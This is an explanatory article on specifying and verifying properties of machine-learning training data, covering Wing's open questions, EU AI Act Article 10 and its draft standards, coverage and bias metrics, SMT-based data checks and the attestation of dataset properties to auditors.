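# Specifying and verifying properties of machine-learning training data

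## What Wing asked about data, and who now has to answer

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Specifying and verifying its training data means stating precisely what properties those examples must have, checking that they have them, and working out what a passed check implies for the model. The approach comes from formal verification, a branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to show that hardware or software behaves as intended. Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, proposed extending it to data in *Trustworthy AI* (2021), a *Communications of the ACM* article made up largely of open research questions. European law now requires some companies to answer a few of these questions.

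### The vocabulary of training data

Suppose a company wants a machine-learning model to sort job applications, and has 1,000 old applications on file. These form a *dataset*, and each application is a *record*. A record holds *features*, such as years of experience, highest degree and sex, and a *label*, the answer the model should learn to give, which here is whether a recruiter invited the applicant to an interview. The company might put 800 records into a *training set*, from which a learning algorithm derives the model, and keep the other 200 as a *test set*, to measure how often the model's answers match the labels. Many developers also set aside a *validation set*, which they use to choose between versions of the model.

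A *distribution* describes how often each combination of features and labels occurs. It might specify, for instance, that 30% of applicants have less than two years' experience and that recruiters invite one in ten of those. Nobody can observe the distribution itself, and the company has only a *sample*, a finite set of records drawn from it. Most statistical inference from a sample to a distribution relies on the assumption that the records arose independently and from one unchanging source. Old job applications may well violate this assumption, because they come from people who chose to apply to one firm in particular years, and the labels reflect the habits of the recruiters working at the time.

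A *dataset specification* is a requirement precise enough that any given dataset either meets it or does not. An example is "At least 100 of the 1,000 records come from applicants over 50." "The data are diverse" is too vague to qualify, because two careful people could look at the same file and disagree about whether it is diverse.

### From programs to models

The simplest verification task is written M ⊨ P, which means that the program M satisfies the property P. In Wing's example, M is a concurrent program, one whose parts run at the same time, and P is "deadlock free". Suppose two processes move money between accounts a and b, and each must lock both accounts before it changes either. Process 1 locks a and then b, while process 2 locks b and then a. Most runs finish, but if process 1 locks a and process 2 locks b before either has its second lock, both wait forever. Ordinary testing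 can miss this for years because the deadlock depends on timing. A verification tool, such as a model checker or an SMT solver (a program that decides whether any values make a logical formula true), covers every possible order of steps. It either proves that none of them ends in deadlock or returns one that does as a counterexample, which the engineer can use to work out the repair. Here, the repair is to make both processes lock a first.

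Whether process 1 is safe therefore depends on what runs alongside it. Verifiers write their assumptions about those other processes as an environment E, and the task becomes proving E, M ⊨ P. Process 1 never deadlocks in an environment where every other process locks a before b, but the proof does not apply to other environments. For a printer driver, E might be a model of the operating system.

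Wing keeps the shape of this formula and changes what the letters stand for. M becomes a machine-learned model, and P a property such as robustness, fairness or privacy. Such models compute with probabilities and real numbers, and the properties often do too, so the reasoning behind the symbol ⊨ has to cope with more than discrete logic. Wing thinks the role of data may be the more important difference. Developers build a model from data and then use it on other data, and she proposes to state the assumptions about both explicitly. The formula, which already stood in Wing's preprint *Trustworthy AI* (2020), is

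D, M ⊨ P

where D is the data.

A small calculation shows why the formula needs the D. Let M be a model that invites every applicant with at least five years' experience, and let P be the requirement that invitation rates for men and women differ by at most 5 percentage points:

| Pr(M invites | man) − Pr(M invites | woman) | ≤ 0.05

with both probabilities computed under D. If 40% of the men and 38% of the women who apply have five years' experience, the gap is 2 points and P holds. The next year the firm advertises at universities, many young women apply, and the shares become 40% and 25%. The gap is now 15 points and P fails, although nobody has touched M. The statement "this model is fair", in this sense of fair, is neither true nor false until someone says for which applicants.

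Wing divides D into *available data*, which developers use to train and test the model, and *unseen data*, on which the model has to work but which it has not processed before. The 1,000 old applications are available data, and next year's applications are unseen. Anyone with access can check a claim about the old applications by going through a finite file and counting, but a claim about next year's applicants is an assumption, however well founded. When Wing writes about specifying D, she often means stating this assumption as a distribution, or as a random process that generates the inputs the model will receive.

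In traditional verification, P usually begins with "for all", as in "for all inputs" or "for all orders of execution". Wing rejects the obvious analogue, proving P for all data distributions, because a model is meant to work only for the distributions that real-world phenomena produce. In the hiring example, only a rule that invites everybody or nobody would satisfy P for all distributions. For any other fixed rule, one can construct a distribution in which all the men who apply get one answer and all the women get the other, a gap of 100 points. A useful proof therefore has to cover fewer distributions, and somebody has to specify which ones.

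### Ten questions

The 2021 article contains ten bulleted questions on data, several of them with more than one part. They are given here in the article's order and under its three headings, with numbers for later reference. Two concern the collection and partitioning of available data:

- **Q1.** How much data does it take to build a model with property P? More data tends to make a model more accurate, but does it also make it fairer or more robust? If P fails, what new kind of data should the developer collect?
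- **Q2.** How should the developer divide the available data into training and test sets, and what does that division guarantee about P? Would another division be better if several properties mattered at once, or if the developer were willing to trade one for another?

The sorting software shows why the answer to Q2 can depend on the property. With 200 randomly chosen test records, the model's measured accuracy has a margin of error of at most about 7 percentage points (two standard errors). If only 20 of those records come from applicants over 50, the margin for that group can reach 22 points. A test set that is good enough for estimating overall accuracy may therefore be close to useless for estimating accuracy among applicants over 50.

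Four questions concern the specification of unseen data:

- **Q3.** How can one specify data, or characterise their properties? A normal distribution needs only a mean and a variance, and probabilistic programming languages such as Stan can express more complicated statistical models. But what about large real datasets that fit no common model, or that need thousands of parameters?
- **Q4.** How can anyone trust the specification of D, if it rests on the same assumptions as the model?
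- **Q5.** How does the specification of unseen data relate to that of the data on which the developer trained and tested the model?
- **Q6.** For which class of distributions should P hold? An image classifier should perhaps tolerate rotated or darkened pictures, which is a more interesting demand than tolerance of small changes to arbitrary pixels. A recruiting tool that is fair to one population of applicants should ideally be fair to future ones that are "similar", in some formal sense that still needs a definition.

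The last four concern the verification task itself, that is, checking data and models and repairing what fails:

- **Q7.** How does one check available data for a desired property? To find out whether a dataset is fair, for example, what should one measure?
- **Q8.** If the property does not hold, how does one fix the model, amend the property or decide which new data to collect? What plays the part of a counterexample, and how does one use it?
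- **Q9.** How can an explicit specification of unseen data help with verification, as an explicit E does for ordinary programs?
- **Q10.** How can standard verification techniques be made to work over whole distributions?

Q7 can be answered only after someone has turned "fair" into a measurable condition, though it still looks the easiest of these because the data are there to inspect. Q8 is harder than its counterpart for programs. An engineer can replay the steps that led to a deadlock, but a 15-point gap between men and women cannot be traced to any single record. The developer could also address the gap in several ways, by changing the model, relaxing the limit or recruiting differently.

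Most of the questions were still open four years later. Wing gave a summer-school lecture on 30 June 2025, and notes compiled by three listeners were published as Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2025). The notes describe several problems in the formal verification of AI as "yet to be solved". They repeat all four questions on the verification task nearly word for word, but leave out the part of Q8 about counterexamples. They also repeat the questions of how to specify unseen data (Q3) and how it relates to the training data (Q5), and mention that any specification needs assumptions, which is the starting point of Q4. They omit the question about the class of distributions (Q6) and both questions on collection and partitioning. Because the notes are only five pages long, these omissions don't show that Wing considered the questions settled, and nothing in the notes suggests an answer to them.

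### Article 10 and its unfinished standards

Wing was writing for researchers, but in the European Union the providers of high-risk AI systems now have to answer such questions. Providers are the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market under their own name. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires their training, validation and test sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete in view of the system's purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses, along with credit scoring, exam scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery. The maker of the job-application software above would therefore have to check its 1,000 records (Q7) and decide whom they should represent, which raises the question of how available data relates to unseen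 data (Q5).

Companies have more time for this than the 2024 law gave them. Most of the high-risk obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Shortly before that date, the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, 2026). CV-sorting software is standalone, while the AI in a surgical robot is embedded.

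The delay happened partly because the technical standards were not ready. The law attaches no measure or threshold to "sufficiently representative", so the phrase is not yet a dataset specification. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply this detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they translate legal requirements into technical specifications and that providers can use them to demonstrate compliance. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them in a joint committee, JTC 21. Two of its drafts deal with data.

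The draft European standard on dataset quality and governance is prEN 18284. It covers training, validation and test data for any AI technology. According to *Artificial Intelligence - Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, the standard is meant to provide metrics and a methodology for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. These are close to the four criteria in Article 10, so a provider would look to this standard for a way to measure them.

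The other draft, prEN 18283, deals with bias in data and in algorithm design. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence - Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) covers, among other things, bias that the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". Under that wording, much of the work stays with the company, which must first say which differences between groups it considers unwanted.

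Checking for bias is also legally difficult, because a company comparing ethnic groups needs to know who belongs to which, and EU data-protection law restricts the processing of such information. The 2024 version of Article 10, paragraph 5, allowed it for detecting and correcting bias, under strict conditions. The Omnibus has since extended the legal basis for some of this processing, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The standards may offer little help. James Davenport, who convenes the responsible working group, explained in the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* that the group had not standardised the paragraph because it is a conditional permission rather than a requirement, there was little earlier work to build on, and the committee lacked specific knowledge. He also wondered how one would standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary", and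 said that help would be welcome.

Neither data standard was finished by early December 2026. EN 18286, the first AI Act standard to appear, concerns quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. In July, Danish Standards reported that both data drafts were with the European Commission and would probably go out for public consultation in September. The bias draft seems to have run a little late, since DIN lists a draft edition dated November 2026 and national bodies normally issue such editions for comment. In August, DIN listed no draft edition of the dataset-quality standard.

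The committee is working under a shortened procedure. Under the rules in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), if the consultation on a draft ends positively, the draft skips the formal vote and the comments go into the next version. For the data standards, this could mean that a well-founded objection to, say, a measure of representativeness changes nothing in the first published text. Outsiders also have trouble following the work. On 27 November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, called for more transparency in how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Until the two drafts are final, providers have to choose their own measures. The *Data and data governance guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency,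 refers to both drafts and to ISO/IEC 5259, an international series of standards on data quality for machine learning.

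## Writing the specification: coverage, representativeness and bias

Article 10 does not define "sufficiently representative". A phrase like this can be checked only after someone rewrites it as a condition on records, counts or distances. In *Don't Blame the Model, Verify the Data*, Park, Geißler and colleagues (2026) sort such conditions into record-level, aggregate and relational properties. In their notation, the m records are numbered from 0, and D[i][j] is the value of feature j in record i.

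A record-level property constrains every record separately. Their example is range validity:

∀i. (0 ≤ i < m) → low ≤ D[i][j] < high

With low = 16 and high = 100 for an applicant's age, a single record with the age 430 violates the property.

An aggregate property, such as class balance, depends on a count, a median or another summary of many records. Class balance requires each of l labels to appear at least m/(l·B) times in a dataset of m records, where B is a tolerance the user chooses. At B = 1 all labels must be equally frequent, and larger values allow more imbalance. The German Credit dataset, a standard benchmark, describes 1,000 bank customers, 700 of them labelled good credit risks and 300 bad. At B = 2 each label needs 1,000/(2·2) = 250 records, and the data pass. At B = 1.5 each needs 334, and they fail. Nothing in the file determines the right B, and a developer who picks it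 after counting the labels can make almost any dataset pass.

Relational properties connect records with one another, as a ban on duplicates does, or with the space of possible values. Well-distributedness rules out large gaps:

¬∃p ∀i. (0 ≤ i < m) → dist(p, D[i][j]) > d

The property requires every point p to be within d of at least one record. If d is 3 years and the file has applicants aged 41 and 49 but none in between, then p = 45 violates the property. The specification also has to limit p to an interval, say 18 to 70, because otherwise every dataset would violate the property at an age of 1,000.

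Park and colleagues match these examples to the criteria of Article 10: range validity to soundness, class balance to representativeness, and well-distributedness to completeness. They add that this matching does not formalise the Article, which also requires governance processes and data that fit the context of use. The link between class balance and representativeness is especially weak. If one card payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a file with the same proportion represents payments well but fails class balance at any tolerance below 500.

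### Coverage

A dataset can have no gaps in any single feature and still lack some combinations of values. The job-application file might contain every age and every level of experience but nobody over 50 who is new to the profession. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, addresses combinations in its guidance on machine learning. The guidance relies on the *operational design domain* (ODD), the range of conditions under which a system should work, written as parameters and their limits.

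*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) traces the requirement through several of EASA's objectives. Under DA-04, the applicant writes down the quality requirements for training, validation and test data, including completeness and representativeness. Under DM-08, the applicant confirms that the test data cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". In LM-16, EASA anticipates coverage of pairs of parameter values. EASA does not specify how to measure any of this or what level is necessary.

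Engineers settle for covering pairs because full coverage takes too many records. Suppose an ODD has 10 parameters and engineers divide each into 5 ranges. Full coverage then requires at least one record in each of 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 cells. But there are only 45 pairs of parameters, with 25 combinations each, which makes 1,125 pairs of values. Since every record contains 45 of these pairs of values, a few dozen well-chosen records can cover them all.

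Pairwise coverage does not guarantee that every combination of three or more values occurs. Suppose a driving dataset has four scenes: a rainy night without pedestrians, a dry night with a pedestrian, a rainy day with a pedestrian, and a dry day without one. Every pair of values occurs, including night with rain, night with pedestrian and rain with pedestrian. But no scene shows a pedestrian on a rainy night, so a model that fails only in that case would pass a test on this dataset. Engineers can require all triples instead, which in the ODD with 10 parameters raises the number of required combinations from 1,125 to 15,000.

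Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, attempt full coverage for VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They describe an encounter by five variables: the difference in altitude (100 bins), the vertical speeds of the two aircraft (32 bins each), the seconds until their closest approach (60) and the previous advice (9). These give 55,296,000 combinations, which they reduce to 192,000 by ignoring the previous advice and holding the other aircraft's vertical speed constant.

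Two more rules cut this to 76,416. One removes encounters in which the aircraft cannot meet in time. At the maximum rate of 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft changes altitude by 533 feet in ten seconds, so it cannot reach another aircraft 1,000 feet above it. The other removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically.

When checked against this list, 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations by the same team covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 relevant ones (2.62%). Low coverage is unsurprising because the simulations were not designed to fill the ODD, but the figures show that a large dataset can leave most combinations uncovered. The method also lists the 74,415 relevant combinations that are missing, which engineers can turn into new simulations. The paper notes that a single record is enough to cover a combination, so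 coverage does not prove that the model behaves correctly there.

Some of the reductions are harder to defend than others. Holding the other aircraft's vertical speed constant limits the result to encounters in which that aircraft flies level. The rule about aircraft moving apart also seems inconsistent with the one about reachable altitudes, which assumes that a pilot can switch to the maximum rate at once, because a pilot who can do that can also turn a descent into a climb.

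Experts usually define the ODD early in development. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive it from recorded data instead. They place a bell-shaped function on each recorded state, and a new state belongs to the ODD if the functions' combined value there is high enough. This can capture relationships that are hard to write down, such as the effect of weather on landing speed. The resulting ODD is less suitable for judging the coverage of the same records, because unrecorded conditions will mostly fall outside it and so will not count as gaps.

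### Representativeness

Test data that covers every required case can still contain those cases in different proportions, and the proportions can decide whether a model passes. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and whose maker has promised 90% accuracy. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. A test set that matches Germany's ratio of about three dogs to every four cats gives 90.7%. Data can only be called representative relative to a named population, which in this example is pictures of cats and dogs taken in Germany.

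Wiesbrock extends the ODD with probabilities. The description starts with an ontology, a formal list of the things that can occur, with their properties and relations. The ontology divides all possible situations into classes, each with a probability. If 3/7 of the pictures show dogs and a third of the dogs are black, the class "black dog" has probability 1/7.

Nobody could fill in such a table by hand for an automatic train, with its signals, curves, weather and road crossings. The modeller therefore specifies how often each value of a property occurs on its own and adds rules for the dependencies between properties (it is warmer in summer than in winter). An algorithm then computes the joint distribution. This gives customers, developers and auditors an explicit model to debate before testing begins, though it doesn't show that the model's probabilities are true.

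Once there is a target distribution P, one can measure how far the observed distribution Q is from it. In their paper on representativeness, Stefani and colleagues use two measures, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and Cramér's V:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

V = √( Σ (Q(x) − P(x))² / P(x) )

The sums run over all bins x, and both measures are zero if the distributions are identical. For the tester with 900 cats, P is 3/7 dogs and 4/7 cats, while Q is 0.1 dogs and 0.9 cats. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 0.36 and V is 0.66. EASA sets no limits for either measure, so the paper proposes its own. A KL divergence below 0.15 or a V below 0.2 is at least "good", while a KL divergence of 0.5 or more or a V of 0.4 or more is a "fail". By these limits, the cat-heavy test set is "poor" on KL divergence and a "fail" on V.

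EASA's guidance also mentions the chi-squared test, which gives the probability of a deviation at least as large as the one observed if the data came from the target distribution. The test was useless for the dataset's 1.97 million rows, because with so many records even trivial deviations become statistically significant. It rejected the distribution of time to closest approach, which matched its uniform target almost perfectly (KL divergence 0.0002).

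Data can cover most of a variable's range without being representative, as the altitude difference in the same data shows. The records occupy 89.65% of the bins, but their KL divergence from the assumed normal distribution is 1.04, which clearly fails the representativeness check. Most records lie within 500 feet of zero, whereas the assumed distribution spreads over 2,800 feet in each direction. The authors concede that the assumed distribution may be partly responsible for the mismatch, since real encounters cluster at small altitude differences.

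They also report a "good" V of 0.17 for these data, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. If V were that small, moving about 8% of the records to other bins could produce the target exactly, but a distribution this peaked would need far more records moved. They may have scaled the published values differently.

A specification should therefore state the measure and its limit as well as the target. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) lists 60 data-quality metrics for medical AI, 18 of which concern distributions. The specification should also state whether the match has to hold for combinations of parameters. Stefani and colleagues compare one parameter at a time, and a dataset of job applications could pass such a check on age and on sex even if nearly all its older applicants were men.

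### Bias

ETSI, a European standards organisation, defines 18 metrics in *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a technical report that is not itself a binding standard. Two of them concern bias. Measurement bias is the average difference between recorded and true values:

mean bias = (1/n) · Σ (observed − expected)

In ETSI's example, an air-quality sensor reads 0.62 micrograms per cubic metre too low on average. Calculating this average error requires a trusted reference value for every record, which a company rarely has for data about people.

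For representation bias, ETSI uses the disparate impact ratio:

DIR = Pr(favourable outcome | protected group) / Pr(favourable outcome | reference group)

A ratio below 0.8 often counts as evidence of bias. If 80 of 100 applicants from one district get an interview and 56 of 100 from another do, the ratio is 0.70. ETSI also applies the formula to the Adult dataset, an extract from 1994 US census data that researchers often use to train income classifiers. In its 32,561 training records, 6,662 of 21,790 men (30.6%) are labelled as earning over $50,000 a year, compared with 1,179 of 10,771 women (10.9%), which gives a ratio of 0.36.

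Despite the metric's name, this number does not depend on how many women the dataset contains. Women make up 33% of the records, although they were nearly half of the American workforce at the time, and the ratio would be the same if they made up 3%. ETSI's coverage metric does not reveal the shortage either. The dataset scores 100% because it includes all five racial categories of the census, and one person per category would have been enough. A specification for bias therefore needs separate limits for each group's share of the records and for its labels.

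ETSI calls the ratio of 0.36 a "clear numerical indicator of social fairness issues" but does not examine what caused the gap. The data could be at fault, either because the income labels were wrong more often for women or because the sample missed many women with high incomes. The data could also be accurate, and American women in 1994 were much less likely to earn over $50,000, whether because of discrimination, shorter working hours or the jobs they held. The ratio alone cannot show which explanation is right. That would require comparing the labels with tax records and the sample with official statistics.

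A gap between groups in the data can be accurate and still be unwanted. A model that forecasts tax revenue should reproduce a real pay gap, but a model that suggests salaries to employers would help perpetuate the gap by reproducing it. The distinction between inaccurate and unwanted gaps is less clear for the job applications, because the labels are recruiters' decisions and there is no independent fact to check them against.

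If the gap does exist in the target population, no dataset can both match that population and reach a ratio of 0.8. Reaching that ratio in the Adult data by deleting women with low incomes takes 5,951 deletions and lowers the share of women from 33% to 18%, which worsens the shortage of women. The developer could instead add about 1,900 records of high-earning women, but the data would then not match the country as it was in 1994. The specification has to state whether matching the population or reaching the ratio takes priority.

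Conflicts over group size are easier to resolve. Wiesbrock imagines a train system that must miss no more than one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion but two dark-skinned people in 100 million. If the groups are equally large, the average roughly meets the requirement even though the system fails it for half the population. Wiesbrock proposes imposing the limit on each group separately and drawing each group's test cases from the ODD's distribution for that group.

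The same approach works for a test set of 200 job applications. The company can include 100 applicants over 50, instead of the 20 that a random draw would produce, and then give that group a weight of 10% when it calculates overall accuracy.

### Requirements nobody wrote down

Many requirements are never specified because they are implicit in the programs that use the data. Engineers try to catch violations with *data unit tests*, sets of executable constraints that a batch of data must satisfy before a program receives it. A constraint might require a value in column A for at least 99% of the rows in which column B exceeds 10. Amazon's Deequ and Google's TensorFlow Data Validation can suggest constraints automatically by profiling a sample of good data, recording for instance which values occur and how many are missing.

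*PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) gives the example of a fictitious travel company that checks its bookings with a test Deequ derived from a sample of them. The test passes a batch in which a completed booking has no email address, and the program that sends out discounts crashes. The next night the test rejects a batch because of an unfamiliar location code, "GER", and a rare guest category, both harmless. The engineers forward the batch by hand, and a training script then fails for an unrelated reason. The script divides revenue by its standard deviation, which is zero in this batch. Only someone who had read the programs could have anticipated the two failures.

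PrismaDV uses a large language model to do this reading. It profiles the data, identifies the columns that a program uses and traces the lines of code that process them. The model uses these lines to infer assumptions in plain English, such as "every completed booking has an email address", and translates them into constraints. The system then discards any constraint that does not run or that the sample violates. Each remaining constraint keeps a link to its assumption and to the code behind it, so that an engineer can correct mistakes. *Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026), a paper by the same authors on the system's interface, gives the example of a list of permitted statuses from which the model has omitted "PENDING". The engineer edits the English sentence, and the system rewrites the constraint.

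ICDBench, one of two benchmarks the authors built, has 63 cases. Each case has code that contains a hidden assumption, one batch of data that satisfies the assumption and one that violates it. With GPT-5 as its language model, PrismaDV wrongly rejected 2 of the good batches and missed 15 of the bad ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 87.8%, compared with 66.7% for the best alternative, a single prompt to GPT-5 with two worked examples.

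EIDBench is closer to real use. It has 60 programs and five datasets, with 25 deliberately corrupted batches per dataset. A corruption may be harmless to a particular program, so 827 of the 1,500 program-batch combinations are safe and 673 are bad. PrismaDV's F1 score on EIDBench was 77.4%, compared with 51.3% for the best alternative.

These scores treat "safe" as the class to be detected. A user who mainly wants to stop bad data should look at the F1 score for bad batches, which follows from the published counts:

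| Method | Safe batches rejected (of 827) | Bad batches missed (of 673) | F1, safe (published) | F1, bad (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deequ | 693 | 113 | 24.2% | 58% |
| TensorFlow Data Validation | 475 | 217 | 50.3% | 57% |
| Prompt with examples, GPT-5 mini | 612 | 103 | 51.3% | 61% |
| SWE-agent (a coding agent), GPT-5 | 648 | 51 | 47.2% | 64% |
| PrismaDV, GPT-5 | 112 | 305 | 77.4% | 64% |
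| PrismaDV, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 276 | 140 | 72.9% | 72% |

On bad batches, the GPT-5 version of PrismaDV scores no better than the coding agent, where rejecting every batch would score 62%. This version raises far fewer false alarms than the alternatives but misses 45% of the bad batches. The Gemini 2.5 Flash version balances the two kinds of error better and still leads by about 8 points. Both language models date from 2025, so current ones may well make fewer errors.

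PrismaDV is also limited to requirements that the code depends on, and better models would not change that. A script that trains a model on job applications runs normally even if the file has no applicants over 50, so a person still has to specify that the file should include at least 100 such applicants.

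## Checking a dataset against its specification

Anyone with the file of job applications can check whether it includes 100 applicants over 50 by counting them. Checking is harder when a requirement concerns something missing from the data, such as a gap between two ages, because there is no record to look at. It is also harder when the person who needs convincing, perhaps an auditor or a customer, has no right to see the data.

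### One formula for the table and the requirement

López, Labonne and Poletti (2021), in *Toward Formal Data Set Verification for Building Effective Machine Learning Models*, check data with an SMT solver. Their program first turns the table into a formula that states the number of records, m, and the content of every cell. For five records with one feature and no labels, the formula amounts to:

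(m = 5) ∧ (D[0] = 0.05) ∧ (D[1] = 0.2) ∧ (D[2] = 0.5) ∧ (D[3] = 0.55) ∧ (D[4] = 0.9)

The requirement is another formula about the same symbols, and the solver looks for values that make both formulas true. The table formula already fixes every cell, so such values exist only if the data meet the requirement. A result of "satisfiable" therefore means that the data pass. If m is 5 and the requirement is m ≥ 100, no values make both formulas true, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the data fail.

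That answer gives no hint of what to repair. To get a counterexample, one asserts the negation of the requirement instead. Suppose that no point between 0 and 1 may lie more than 0.15 from a record. The negation is that such a point exists:

∃p. 0 ≤ p ≤ 1 ∧ |p − 0.05| > 0.15 ∧ |p − 0.2| > 0.15 ∧ |p − 0.5| > 0.15 ∧ |p − 0.55| > 0.15 ∧ |p − 0.9| > 0.15

Like the ages in the previous section, p needs limits, because without them no finite dataset would pass. Since the solver checks the negation of the specification, "satisfiable" means that the data fail, and the solver also returns a value of p where they fail. Here it could return any point between 0.70 and 0.75, such as 0.725, which is 0.175 from the nearest records, so the developer knows where to collect more data. A new record anywhere from 0.6 to 0.85 would close this gap. The gap between 0.2 and 0.5 is just small enough to pass, since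 its midpoint is exactly 0.15 from both records.

This partially answers Wing's question about what serves as a counterexample (Q8). For a range check, the counterexample is the offending record's number, and for class balance it is a label. At a tolerance of 1.5, the German Credit data are 34 bad risks short, but adding 34 would not be enough because each new record also raises the requirement. The data need 50 more, for a total of 350 bad risks among 1,050 customers. A 15-point gap between the invitation rates of men and women still has no such counterexample. The table already fixes both rates, so the solver can confirm the gap but has nothing to search for.

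### How long the solver takes

López and colleagues tried their program on at most about 120 records. Most checks took a fraction of a second, but the solver returned "unknown" for every check for gaps. Park and colleagues later ran 22 experiments on real data from German Credit and Bank Marketing. Bank Marketing has 45,211 records and 16 features. They used the solver Z3 on a MacBook Air with an M2 chip and 8 GB of memory, and stopped any run after ten minutes.

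The solver's running time depended heavily on the form of the formula. A compact formula for class balance uses a function that goes through the records and counts a label, and it requires the count to be high enough for every label. The solver has to unfold the function step by step and work out which instances of "for every label" it needs. A script can instead write out the condition record by record, which makes the formula much longer but removes both the function and the "for every". On 1,000 records of German Credit, the compact version took 103.4 seconds and the expanded one took 0.049 seconds.

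| Check | Records | Compact formula | Expanded formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class balance, German Credit | 1,000 | 103.4 s | 0.049 s |
| Class balance, Bank Marketing | 5,000 | 521.9 s | 0.071 s |
| Class balance, Bank Marketing | 40,000 | over 600 s | 0.393 s |
| Range of one feature, Bank Marketing | 10,000 | 458.8 s | 11.3 s |
| Range of one feature, Bank Marketing | 40,000 | over 600 s | 256.2 s |

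Leaving out irrelevant columns also made checking faster. The last check in the table took 13 seconds instead of 256 when the formula contained only the feature under test.

Well-distributedness, the ban on large gaps, was the hardest property to check. A script cannot write it out case by case because it applies to infinitely many possible points. Park and colleagues simplified the task to a single feature, but solving times were still erratic. The solver took 0.63 seconds for 500 records, 585.9 seconds for 600 and 250.6 seconds for 700. They then squared both sides of the distance condition to remove a square root, which solvers handle badly. This raised the number of records they could check from 700 to 10,000, and dropping the irrelevant columns raised it to 40,000. Solving times remained somewhat irregular, so a developer cannot safely predict from one run how long a slightly larger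 dataset will take.

None of the checks in these experiments needs a solver. A few lines of code can count the labels in one pass. Another short program can find gaps in a single feature by sorting the values, looking for neighbours more than 2d apart, and checking the two ends of the interval. Either program would process 45,000 records in well under a second. The script that writes an expanded formula has to go through all the records anyway, and an engineer can make a mistake in a formula as easily as in a program. The solver does have the advantage of exact arithmetic. With ordinary floating-point numbers, 0.5 − 0.35 comes out slightly above 0.15, so a careless script would report a gap at 0.35 in the example above.

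A solver is more useful for checking the specification itself. López and colleagues insist that the requirements not contradict one another, since otherwise no dataset can pass. Suppose a company wants a test set of 200 applications to include at least 100 people over 50, and wants the share of people over 50 to be within 5 percentage points of the 10% found among all applicants. A solver can show that these requirements are incompatible before anyone collects a record. A person could easily miss such a conflict in a specification with dozens of requirements.

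The other promising use for solvers is finding gaps in many features at once. Sorting does not work there, and the missing point may also have to obey rules, such as those that determine which aircraft encounters are physically possible. But López and colleagues' solver returned "unknown" on this kind of search, and Park and colleagues avoided it by using one feature. The case for using solvers to check data therefore depends largely on tasks that these experiments have not shown solvers can do.

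### When the checker may not see the data

A company may be unable to show an auditor its training data because the records are confidential, or unwilling because they are valuable. It then needs an *attestation*, a procedure that convinces an outsider that the data have a property without revealing the data. The attestation must establish both that the dataset has the property and that the company trained its model on that dataset. Otherwise, the company could prove that one dataset is balanced and then train on another.

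*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) compares three methods for attesting distributional properties of a dataset. Its main example of such a property is the proportion of records from a particular group, such as women.

**Inference from the model** adapts an attack that extracts information about training data from a finished model. The auditor needs data similar to the training data and full access to the model's parameters. The auditor trains about 1,000 models on samples of this data with different proportions of women, then trains a classifier to recognise the proportion from the parameters of a model's first layer. The auditor then applies the classifier to the company's model. On one A100 graphics processor, the preparation took about an hour for census data and six hours for X-ray images. The auditor can reuse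 the classifier for other companies if the requirement stays the same.

The method works well only for extreme proportions. Duddu and colleagues set the classifier to accept 5% of the models it should reject. On the census data, it recognised every model trained on data with no women or only women. When the requirement was 50% women, give or take 10 percentage points, it accepted 13% of the models that met it. When the requirement was 70% white people, it accepted 5%, no better than chance. Results on the X-rays were better but ranged from 39% to 99%.

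A dishonest company can also tamper with the model's first layer and retrain the others, which hardly affects accuracy. In tests on a network of scientific citations, where the property was the average number of links per paper, every manipulated model passed. When Duddu and colleagues added manipulated models to the classifier's training data, none passed on the citation data, but up to 35% still passed on the census data. Although they conclude that this change makes the method robust, 35% is too many for an audit that companies have a reason to cheat.

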